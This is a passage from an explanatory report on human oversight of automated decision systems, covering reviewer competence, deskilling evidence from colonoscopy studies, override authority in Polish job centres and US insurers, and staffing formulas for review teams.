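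Despite this warning, the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI's overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

This was still enough to change who got chosen. Professionals without AI favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own stated preferences affected their choices about equally in all three groups.

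Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight may not prevent discrimination, and EU Policy Lab (2025) adds in the Commission's own summary that oversight may even perpetuate it. That seems right for reviewers working under the study's conditions. But the researchers warned the professionals about discrimination without instructing them to correct it, and paid them only for picking good performers. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, so a reviewer told to disregard gender and nationality could have ignored those two grades and compared the rest.

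The researchers later interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They also asked for more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override the AI. This suggests that an employer should state the norm it wants reviewers to apply, for example by telling recruiters to disregard any part of a score that depends on gender or nationality. The experiment did not test such a rule, so it is unclear how well reviewers would apply it.

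The employer also has to decide whose idea of fairness applies. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the provider's interpretation of fairness binds the deployer's reviewers. Suppose a job has 100 qualified applicants, 60 women and 40 men, and the council will interview 20. If fairness means equal numbers of men and women, the shortlist should have ten of each. If fairness means an equal chance for every qualified applicant, the shortlist will have about twelve women and eight men. A recruiter who sees twelve women and eight men cannot tell whether to intervene until someone has chosen between these standards. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that ideas about the correct outcome can change, so the council should review its choice from time to time.

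### What a reviewer needs to know

The AI Act requires deployers to choose competent reviewers but does not list what the reviewers need to know. A reviewer needs to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong output. A recruiter who has never heard of a foreign engineering qualification may not realise that the tool was wrong to treat its holder as unqualified. General recruitment experience will not help much with this, so the council may need an engineer to help review applications for engineering jobs.

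The reviewer also needs to know how this system fails. The provider should explain this in the instructions for use, but may not know everything. Many tools rely on a general-purpose model from another company, and Punzi and colleagues warn that missing technical information about such models can make it harder for deployers to oversee the finished tool. The council can find some failures by experiment, for instance by submitting the same CV in one column and in two, or with and without a career break, and checking whether the score changes.

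Medicine has gone further than most fields in setting out what to teach. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI tools can mark possible growths on the screen. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum for doctors who use AI in this and similar examinations. In it, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, make six recommendations:

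- doctors should be competent in the standard procedure before they use AI for it;
- they should understand the basic concepts of AI;
- they should get practical training on approved systems;
- they should know the biases that affect people who work with AI;
- they should learn not to rely on AI alone for clinical decisions;
- hospitals should monitor results, such as detection rates, before, during and after they introduce AI.

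The biases include automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen a system make a mistake then ignore its good advice. A recruiter trained only on the tool's worst errors might develop algorithm aversion. Training cases should therefore include correct rankings that look odd at first, so that recruiters also learn when to leave the output alone.

Between 90% and 99% of the experts who voted agreed with each recommendation, but the curriculum rests on expert opinion because the society found no suitable prospective studies. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established way to eliminate these biases and that no study has tested training for this purpose. They also suggest that practice with a specific tool may matter more than theory. An organisation therefore shouldn't treat a certificate from a course on automation bias as evidence that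 someone can resist it.

Practice teaches little if people never learn whether they were right. The professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained about this. A council could give its recruiters some feedback by telling them how the people they added to the shortlist performed at interview.

### Whether reviewers lose skill

Even a competent reviewer may lose skill if the system does most of the work. Bainbridge predicted this for plant operators in 1983. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once introduced, the tool was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

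The researchers compared only examinations without AI, and counted how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the introduction of AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). In the three months after an initial period of familiarisation, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

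Because this is a before-and-after comparison, other changes that winter could explain some or all of the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long each examination took. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which can happen simply because unusually good results tend not to last. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

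The results with the AI switched on also complicate the explanation, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the tool. If they had lost only their ability to work unaided, their results with AI should have been at least as good as before. Busier clinics or different patients may have lowered all the results, or the doctors may have become less attentive even with the tool on. The difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be due to chance.

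*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss and describes the Polish result as an early signal. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the doctors had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was withdrawn. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

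| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss like the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors took part for about two years on average, and learning during that time could have hidden a loss. Some of them also performed very few examinations in the last phase.

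Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. That would fit a lapse in attention better than a lasting loss of skill, but nobody has tested this by following the same doctors through both situations.

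Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that study, calls the result reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

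### Specifying practice without the AI

None of these studies establishes how much unaided practice a reviewer needs, but they do offer some guidance for a role description.

The organisation should measure its reviewers' unaided performance before it introduces the system, because it cannot reconstruct this baseline afterwards. Mori and colleagues add that a hospital may later need a period without AI to see how its doctors' own ability has changed, and that it should consider withdrawing the tool if the results are bad.

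Working without AI on some days may not be enough. After the AI tool was introduced, the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without it, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Combining unaided practice with feedback on what the reviewer missed therefore seems sensible, although none of these studies tested that combination.

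Routine results are also a poor way to track one person's skill. By a standard calculation, a hospital needs about 800 examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 unaided examinations each in the three months before the introduction, so one doctor would need almost five years to reach 800. A hospital can pool the results of all its doctors, or test each doctor on recorded examinations with known findings.

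Evidence about bowel examinations may not carry over to CVs, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a different skill from weighing up someone's experience. Still, the council could add a precaution to its role description. Once a month, the recruiters would all assess the same 20 applications without seeing the tool's scores, then each compare their reasons with a colleague's and with the tool's ranking. If they missed more qualified applicants than they did before the council bought the tool, they would go back to reading applications unaided for a while. At five minutes per application, the council would have to set aside 100 minutes a month for each recruiter's reading, plus time for the discussion.

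## Giving reviewers the authority to disagree

A recruiter who notices that the tool has misread a CV also needs the power to act on it. A manager can easily give formal permission to override by adding a sentence to the procedure, but practical power depends on whether the change takes effect, how much extra work it causes, and what happens to reviewers who turn out to be wrong. Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers the ability to override and stop a system, but a software company cannot control how its customers' managers react when reviewers do so.

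### Half the counsellors, 0.58% of the cases

Counsellors in Poland's job centres were allowed to disagree with an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, called profiles, but they had little power to do so. They interviewed each person and entered the answers into a program, which combined them with existing records such as age and education. About a third of people were assigned to the third profile, which excluded them from most of the help on offer, and they had no right of appeal.

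Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors changed the profile in only 0.58% of cases. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once, so many of them knew how it worked.

Part of the reason was that counsellors had to type a justification for changing a profile but not for accepting it. Writing one took time, and the ministry could later inspect it. The program also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it registered every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, lack of time was the main obstacle, but staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

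In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. It therefore seems unlikely that their staff sincerely agreed with more than 99% of the profiles, although a low override rate could also mean that the profiles were good. The figures don't show how many profiles were wrong or how much each deterrent contributed.

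The override rate also understates how much staff influenced the results. Counsellors had to fit each person's answers into predefined options, and the 22 listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for people whose main problem was having no address. When overriding is burdensome, staff who disagree with a system may instead adjust what they type into it, which leaves the organisation with no record of the disagreement.

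*How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight had concentrated on people's cognitive limitations and neglected the policies, organisations, professional norms and technology around them. The Polish case supports this, because a course on automation bias would not have removed the green warning or the fear of a supervisor.

### When it is cheaper to agree

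A simple calculation shows how such deterrents work. Suppose a reviewer thinks an output is wrong with probability p, and considers only the trouble that each choice could cause them personally, measured in minutes:

- A is the trouble they face if they accept an output that turns out to be wrong.
- B is the trouble they face if they override an output that turns out to be right.
- W is the extra writing that an override requires.

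Overriding is the cheaper choice when p × A is greater than W + (1 − p) × B, which means when

p > (W + B) / (A + B)

Suppose reviewers lose 60 minutes whether they accept a wrong output or override a correct one. If an override needs no extra writing, they override whenever they think the output is more likely wrong than right. If it needs a 20-minute justification, they have to be 67% sure the output is wrong. If managers are also lenient with people who followed the system, so that accepting a wrong output loses them only 30 minutes, they have to be 89% sure. If they lose only 10 minutes, accepting the output takes less of their time than overriding it, even when they are certain it is wrong.

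Real reviewers also care about the people affected, so they will override more often than this. The right threshold is not always 50%, either. If wrongly stopping a family's benefit does more harm than wrongly paying it for another month, an official should keep paying even when the system is probably right.

If reviewers must justify disagreeing with the system but not agreeing with it, the simplest remedy is to require a written justification for both. But if an office makes 500 decisions a month and each justification takes ten minutes, this would take 83 hours a month. The office could instead ask for a one-line reason for every decision and a full justification for a random tenth, chosen after the reviewer has decided. The full justifications would take about eight hours a month, and reviewers could not avoid them by agreeing.

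### nH Predict and the 1% target

A performance target can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing. In 2020, the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth, whose program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected.

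If the program projects 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The goal would be looser if it applied to an average. For 50 such patients, 1% of the projected 1,000 days is ten days. But a single patient who needs two more weeks would use all of that, unless other patients left early. An employee with such a goal could have full formal permission to disagree but rarely be able to use it.

The company denies that the program decides anything. Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that naviHealth belonged to, called the program a guide for informing care providers and families. According to the company, coverage decisions follow the terms of the patient's plan and the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

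The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, as Becker's recounts in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The judge dismissed several of their claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the case depends on whether they did.

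In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, but not the program's source code. That seems sensible, because the code would not show whether an employee risked a bad evaluation by disagreeing with the program.

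The order also cites a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing fits the families' claim, but other policy changes could also have raised the denial rate.

The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. UnitedHealth Group denies any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from May, the families have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the court extended one deadline in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

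### What the specification has to settle

An organisation can prevent much of this by writing down what reviewers may do before the system goes into use. Disregarding an output means deciding without it, while reversing one means undoing it after it has taken effect. The software may support one and not the other, so the specification should list them separately. For the benefits office that reviews proposals to stop payments, it might look like this:

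| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which outputs may the official disregard? | All of them. The official may decide any case from the file alone. |
| Which may they override? | Any proposal to stop or reduce a payment. The payment then continues without further steps. |
| Which may they reverse? | Any stop from the past three months. The office pays the missing money. |
| Who may stop the system? | Any official may pause one type of proposal for a day. Only the service manager may extend the pause or end it early. |
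| Who has to approve? | Nobody, if the official wants to keep paying. A second official, if the first wants to stop a payment that the system would continue. |
| Who gives reasons? | The official, in one line, whether they agree or disagree with the system. |
| What protects an official who was reasonable but wrong? | Managers judge the decision by what the official could have known at the time. |

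An overpayment is easier to correct than a wrongly stopped payment, so a manager can review a sample of the decisions to keep paying after officials have made them. If every override needed a signature first, busy officials would soon learn to agree with the system.

The people who see a problem first need the power to pause the system, but somebody senior also needs the power to end its use altogether. In FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, the lawyer Arthur Sidney argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system and must accept responsibility when things go wrong. A one-day limit keeps the harm from a mistaken pause small, especially as families continue to receive their money during it.

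Managers need a test for protecting officials who make honest mistakes. If an official keeps paying a family because of a payslip showing a low income, and it later turns out to be forged, the manager can ask whether a competent colleague with the same file and the same time could have made that decision. If so, it should not count against the official. The rule would not protect someone who never opened the file or who treated claimants differently because of their nationality. Managers should apply the same test to officials who accepted a wrong proposal from the system, since otherwise accepting the system's proposals becomes the safest choice.

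### Effective challenge in US banks

US bank regulators developed a similar idea for the models that banks use, for example to estimate loan losses. In their 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

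The guidance made effective challenge depend on reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives to challenge a model if they did not build it and if their pay and the bank's culture reward criticism. They need enough technical knowledge to analyse the model. Their influence comes from explicit authority, their standing in the bank and support from senior management, so even a talented analyst does not provide effective challenge if nobody has to answer their reports.

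A bank should check its regulator's current guidance before treating the 2011 wording as a rule, but the three factors are also useful outside banking. They concern changes to the model, while an override corrects only one output. If officials at the benefits office override the same mistake forty times a week, each family may get the right result, but somebody still needs enough influence to get the model fixed.

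### Distrusting the people who appoint reviewers

A specification protects reviewers from their managers only if the managers follow it. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing oversight on the assumption that the people involved may be incompetent or have bad incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory. Elections, courts and the separation of powers are checks on officials who may abuse their position, and they give citizens better grounds for trusting those officials.

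Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can influence the original decision, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. The proposal has six principles. Two of them, periodical mandates and limited competence, apply only to second-degree overseers. At the benefits office, the principles could work like this:

| Principle | Restraint on the official | Restraint on managers and auditors |
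|---|---|---|
| Justification | Gives a reason for each decision | Managers show evidence that officials can catch errors before they introduce the system |
| Periodical mandates | – | The office changes its auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Three officials decide the hardest cases together | A panel, not one manager, chooses the auditor |
| Limited competence | – | The managers who run the system do not decide complaints about it |
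| Justiciability and accountability | Claimants can appeal against a decision | Claimants can also complain that the review was inadequate |
| Transparency | Auditors can read the decision log | The office publishes its targets, override rates and test results |

The first principle draws on *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), which argues that public bodies should justify an algorithm in writing and support any proposed oversight with evidence that it works. This puts the burden of proof on the people who appoint the reviewers. Changing auditors serves a similar purpose, because an auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the client.

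Laux would use three people for collective decisions because two are almost always too few to pool their judgment. Suppose each official is right in 80% of difficult cases and their mistakes are independent. Two officials will disagree in 32% of cases, leaving no majority. Three can always reach a majority on a yes-or-no question, and it will be right about 90% of the time. But if they discuss the case first, one confident colleague may persuade the others, which would reduce the benefit.

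These principles come from theory, and Laux expects them to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence. A new auditor, for example, may take a year to understand the system. Managers could also apply the checks selectively. If they send only overrides to a panel, reviewers have another reason not to disagree.

### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the organisation has to decide who was responsible. Often the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the reputation of a technological system that they had little power to control. The European Union paper on automated decisions explains that the researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

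One of Elish's cases is the 2009 Air France crash, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot. Like Bainbridge, Elish argues that people are bad at sudden handovers, so a design that relies on them makes human failure likely. The person may still have done something wrong, as the Tempe operator did, but blaming her alone would leave the next operator with the same job.

People and organisations should be responsible for what they control. The provider is responsible for faults in the system and for necessary information missing from the screen. The deployer's managers are responsible for caseloads, targets and training, and a named senior person is responsible for the decision to keep using the system. Reviewers are responsible for how they use the information, time and powers they actually have. AESIA's advice that final responsibility rests with the people who interact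 with the system would instead leave reviewers to take the blame for failures they could not control.

Suppose a benefits official wrongly approves stopping a family's payments because the family's latest payslip is in another department's database. An investigator should ask whether the official could have seen the payslip, had time to look for it and had the power to keep paying. If the official had no access to the database, the investigator should examine the role of whoever made that decision. If the payslip was on the screen and the official had ten uninterrupted minutes to read it, he or she bears at least part of the responsibility.

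Complete immunity would go too far, because reviewers would have less reason to take care. Laux suggests considering liability for overseers who fail intentionally or through negligence. Such a rule could still protect reviewers who make honest mistakes, provided that it treats negligently agreeing with the system as seriously as negligently overriding it.

### Whether free overrides make decisions worse

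Giving reviewers more authority can also lead to worse decisions. Laux notes that algorithm aversion affects experts too, so they may reject advice that is better than their own judgment. If a system is right most of the time, reviewers have many more opportunities to overrule a correct output than to fix a wrong one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers correct 60 of them, a hit rate of 60%. If their false-alarm rate is 5%, they also replace 45 of the 900 correct outputs with wrong decisions, so the total number of errors falls by 15. If their false-alarm rate is 8%, they add 72 errors and the total rises by 12.

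According to Laux, Airbus chose "hard automation", in which the flight system can override the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing chose "soft automation", in which the pilot can override the system. But Boeing's general policy did not give 737 MAX pilots enough practical power over an automatic system that sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The European Union paper recounts that poor training and limited information made the system hard to override, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

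Overrides can also be biased. The Polish ministry's training materials told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. That invites a counsellor to act on a dislike of someone's manner or appearance. One approach counsellors described was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the score. The ministry had promoted profiling as a way to get rid of subjective decisions like these.

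The algorithm was hardly neutral, however. According to AlgorithmWatch, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that it could lead to discrimination, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. A consistent system can make the same unfair decision about thousands of people, and those decisions stand if nobody can override them.

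Officials may make bad overrides, so the benefits office should check overrides without making all of them difficult. It can compare how often each official overrides the system for similar families, and investigate large differences between officials or between groups of claimants. It already requires a second official's approval before anyone stops a payment that the system would continue, which limits the harm a prejudiced official can do alone. If tests show that one type of override does more harm than good, the office should openly withdraw permission for it, so that claimants and auditors know that no person can change that output.

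## Giving reviewers enough time: caseload and staffing

An official who is free to override a proposal still needs time to check whether it is wrong. An organisation can set that time unintentionally when it decides how many reviewers to hire and how many cases its system may flag.

### The staffing formula

Suppose a system flags λ cases a day and a proper review takes t hours, so that the reviews take λ × t hours a day. Each reviewer has h hours a day for reviewing, after breaks, training, meetings and other duties. The organisation plans to fill only a share u of those hours, so each person supplies h × u hours of planned work. Dividing the work by what each person supplies gives the number of reviewers:

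N = λt / (hu)

If a national benefits agency's system flags 2,400 claims a day and a proper review takes 8 minutes, the agency needs 320 hours of review a day. If each reviewer has five hours a day for reviews and every hour is filled, the agency needs 64 reviewers. If it plans to fill only 85% of those hours, each reviewer supplies 4.25 hours a day and the agency needs 76.

If the agency has ten reviewers, they have 50 hours a day between them. To clear every flag, they can spend an average of only 75 seconds on each case, whatever the written procedure prescribes. To keep the 8-minute review with ten people, the agency would have to cut the flags to 375 a day, and even that would leave no slack.

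The time t has to cover everything the reviewer does for a case, including the paperwork. If the agency asks for a full written justification in a random tenth of cases, and each justification takes ten minutes to write, the average review takes a minute longer. The total rises to 360 hours, and the agency needs 85 people instead of 76.

### Why average demand is not enough

With exactly 64 people, the agency could keep up only if the system flagged the same number of claims every day. Suppose it flags 1,800 on Monday and 3,000 on Tuesday. The average is still 2,400, but the staff cannot save Monday's 80 spare hours for Tuesday, which ends with 600 unreviewed claims. An average day already fills everyone's time, so the team has no planned hours to clear them. A team of 76 can review up to 2,850 claims a day, so it would finish Tuesday with 150 left over and could clear them on Wednesday.

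N is the number of people at work, so the agency must employ more than N. If staff are away for 15% of working days because of holidays, illness and training, it needs about 90 employees to have 76 present.

Small teams need more slack than large ones. If cases reach a single reviewer at random and vary a lot in length, the average wait under a standard queueing formula is t × u / (1 − u), where t is the average review time and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. With 8-minute reviews, a case waits 8 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, 45 minutes at 85%, and about two and a half hours at 95%. In a team of 76 that shares one queue, somebody is usually free, so waits are far shorter. But if only one official can read foreign payslips, those cases form a separate queue with a single reviewer.

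Difficult cases also raise the average review time above the typical one. Suppose 80% of the flags take 5 minutes and 20% take 20 minutes. The average is 8 minutes, but a manager who planned for the typical 5 would hire 40 people instead of the 64 needed, even before allowing for slack. If the share of difficult cases rises to 30%, the average becomes 9.5 minutes, and the same number of flags takes 380 hours a day to review, which is all the time a team of 76 can supply.

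### What haste and fatigue do to a review

The European Union paper on automated decisions cites a 2017 study by Cummings of decision support systems, particularly in aviation. When a computer has already offered a solution, people tend to ignore contradictory information or not look for it, and time pressure can make this worse.

A proper review consists mostly of looking for contradictory information, and haste probably reduces this part of the job the most. A hurried official can still read the proposal and agree with it, but has no time to open the payslip that would prove it wrong. If 95% of the flags are correct, an official who agrees with every one will be right 95% of the time without catching any errors. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy could conclude that the 75-second review works well.

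The same paper describes content moderators who have seconds to judge posts that software has flagged, often while looking at graphic violence and without counselling. It argues that these conditions undermine moderation but gives no error rates. Because the moderators are both rushed and distressed, their case cannot show how much either condition matters.

Fatigue limits h, the number of review hours in a day. Deciding cases is more varied than the monitoring in the vigilance experiments, so attention may last longer than half an hour. But an agency should not assume that an official reviews cases as well in the last hour of the day as in the first. It can check by comparing results from the start and end of the day.

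Workload is also hard to separate from other causes. In the Polish colonoscopy study, for example, the fall in detection could be due to busier clinics rather than lost skill. None of this evidence shows how many minutes a reviewer needs for a benefits case or a job application, so each organisation has to measure that itself.

### Measuring the time for a proper review

Activity logs are the easiest source for t, but they give the wrong figure when reviewers are rushing. If ten people are rushing through 2,400 cases, the agency will find from its logs that a review takes 75 seconds. The formula will then give a requirement of ten people, and the agency will conclude that it has enough staff.

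A better method is to measure review time before launch. Trained officials work through a representative set of past cases with known correct answers. They have the complete file, no target, and the same duty to record a reason as they will have after launch. The agency then repeats the exercise with other officials and limits of, say, 4, 8 and 12 minutes. If officials catch clearly more errors with 8 minutes than with 4, but no more with 12, then 8 minutes is a defensible value for t.

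The agency should time each type of task separately. In the European Union paper's example, checking that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. The agency should also time overrides separately, because officials who disagree with the system usually have to find evidence and write it down. If the agency timed only the cases where officials agreed with the system, it would allow too little time for overrides.

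Reviewers may know when they have too little time per case. In early 2022, dashboards at the US health insurer Cigna listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, and four and a half minutes for decisions about hospital discharge. These figures come from a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. One interviewee recalled company doctors objecting that nobody could do these cases well in four minutes. Their objection would have been a good reason to test a longer handle time, though it does not prove that four minutes was too short.

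### When the queue exceeds capacity

Even a well-staffed team will sometimes have more cases than it can review at its usual pace. Unless someone has decided in advance what to do then, reviewers will probably speed up. If flags rose to 3,600 a day, the team of 76 could review them all by cutting each review from 8 minutes to a little over 6. The log would still list every case as reviewed, even though no manager had chosen to lower the standard.

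The agency should therefore set a limit on the queue in advance, based on its deadlines. In the earlier example of a benefit payment, the official had twelve days and needed about eight of them for the payslip and the payment system, so a case could wait about four days before anyone opened it. With a day in reserve, the limit is three days' work, or 8,550 cases for a team of 76. Once the queue reaches that limit, the team leader should be able to take any of these steps without asking for permission:

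- Slow the system. If it rechecks existing claims every week, it can do so every month until the queue is shorter.
- Hold the decisions. Families continue to receive their money until an official has looked at the case. This is the wrong choice for new claims, where holding a decision leaves someone with no income.
- Narrow its use. The agency switches the system off for one type of claim, such as those from self-employed people, and goes back to its ordinary checks.

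Each step has a drawback, usually that the agency finds some fraud or overpayment late or not at all. Managers may prefer to speed up reviews because the drawbacks are harder to see. If so, they should test officials at the new speed first and record who approved the change.

The software also must not treat a missed deadline as consent. Otherwise, on busy days, the families at the back of the queue lose their payments without review.

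### Reviewing fewer cases

An agency that cannot afford 76 people may choose to review only some of the flags. Suppose 120 of the 2,400 daily flags are wrong.

With random sampling, officials might review one flag in ten. That takes 32 hours of staff time a day, but on average only 12 of the 120 wrong flags reach an official. The European Union paper points out that people outside the sample may suffer errors nobody notices, and that reviewers usually look at sampled decisions after they have taken effect. Sampling is better for measuring the system. After 20 working days the officials would have seen 4,800 cases, enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points if their judgments are right. However, a fault that affects one case in a thousand would appear in the sample only about once every four days, and the officials might not recognise it as a pattern.

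The agency could instead send officials the cases about which the model is least confident. Suppose these are the 480 difficult cases, and they contain 82 of the 120 wrong flags. Officials would then see far more of the errors. They would review 80% fewer cases, but their hours would fall only by half, from 320 to 160, because the difficult cases take longer, at 20 minutes each.

The other 38 wrong flags are high-confidence errors, and no official sees them. A model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer when its input is wrong but looks complete, for example when someone else's wages are attached to a claim. If a new fault tripled the number of such errors, officials would see no change in their work. The European Union paper recommends more scrutiny where risk is high or confidence is low. That is sensible as long as the agency also checks a random sample of the high-confidence cases.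 Reviewing 5% of them takes another eight hours a day. Officials would catch only about two of the 38 errors, but if the number tripled, they would find about six a day.

Selecting cases by what is at stake misses different errors. If officials review only large payments, nobody sees the errors in small ones, and thousands of these can add up to a great deal of harm.

Reviewing similar cases together saves time when they raise the same question. An official who has worked out how to treat a one-off holiday bonus can apply the answer to fifty families, and may notice a fault that would have looked like an isolated mistake in a single file. But the official can miss the one family whose "bonus" was really a redundancy payment, and a wrong answer affects all fifty.

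| Method | Hours a day | Wrong flags that reach an official | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every flag | 320 | 120 | Patterns across many cases, unless someone looks for them |
| Random tenth | 32 | 12 | Most individual errors, and rare faults |
| Least confident fifth | 160 | 82 | Confident errors |
| Least confident fifth, plus 5% of the rest | 168 | 84 | Most individual confident errors, though a sharp rise would show |
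| Groups of similar cases | Depends on how alike they are | All, but only as part of a group | Facts that set one case apart |

### Cigna's PxDx reviews

Cases can be grouped to the point where it is doubtful whether anyone reviews them individually. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a program Cigna uses to check bills for certain tests and treatments. The program compares each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers that procedure necessary. If they match, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's doctors, who can refuse payment.

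According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off on fifty claims.

Reviewing 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. That average leaves little room for longer reviews of even a few hard cases. If the doctors had spent four minutes on just one claim in a hundred, those claims alone would have taken 200 hours. Giving every claim four minutes would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 100 doctors reviewing for five hours on each of 40 working days. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told the reporters that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

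Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors refuse claims without examining them. In a response on its website, Cigna describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no algorithms or AI. The company uses it for about 50 low-cost procedures, after treatment. It pays 94% of the claims automatically, and its doctors review those where the codes do not match. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* adds that a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time for individual review.

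The criticism concerns the claims that Cigna refused, so the 94% figure does not rebut it. Whether a second was long enough depends on what the doctors were supposed to decide. If they only had to check whether a code appeared on a list, the computer had already done so, and their signature added nothing. If they had to judge whether a particular patient needed a particular test, a second was far too short. ProPublica describes a case in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. The patient appealed, lost, and then won before an independent reviewer, seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal, so appeals would have exposed few such errors.

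The investigation led to a congressional letter to Cigna and to lawsuits, including one that patients filed in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. It also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PxDx, because Cigna had presented evidence that their insurance claims never went through it. The other three could continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and, for two of them, that it had violated California's law on unfair competition. California allows only a competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm".

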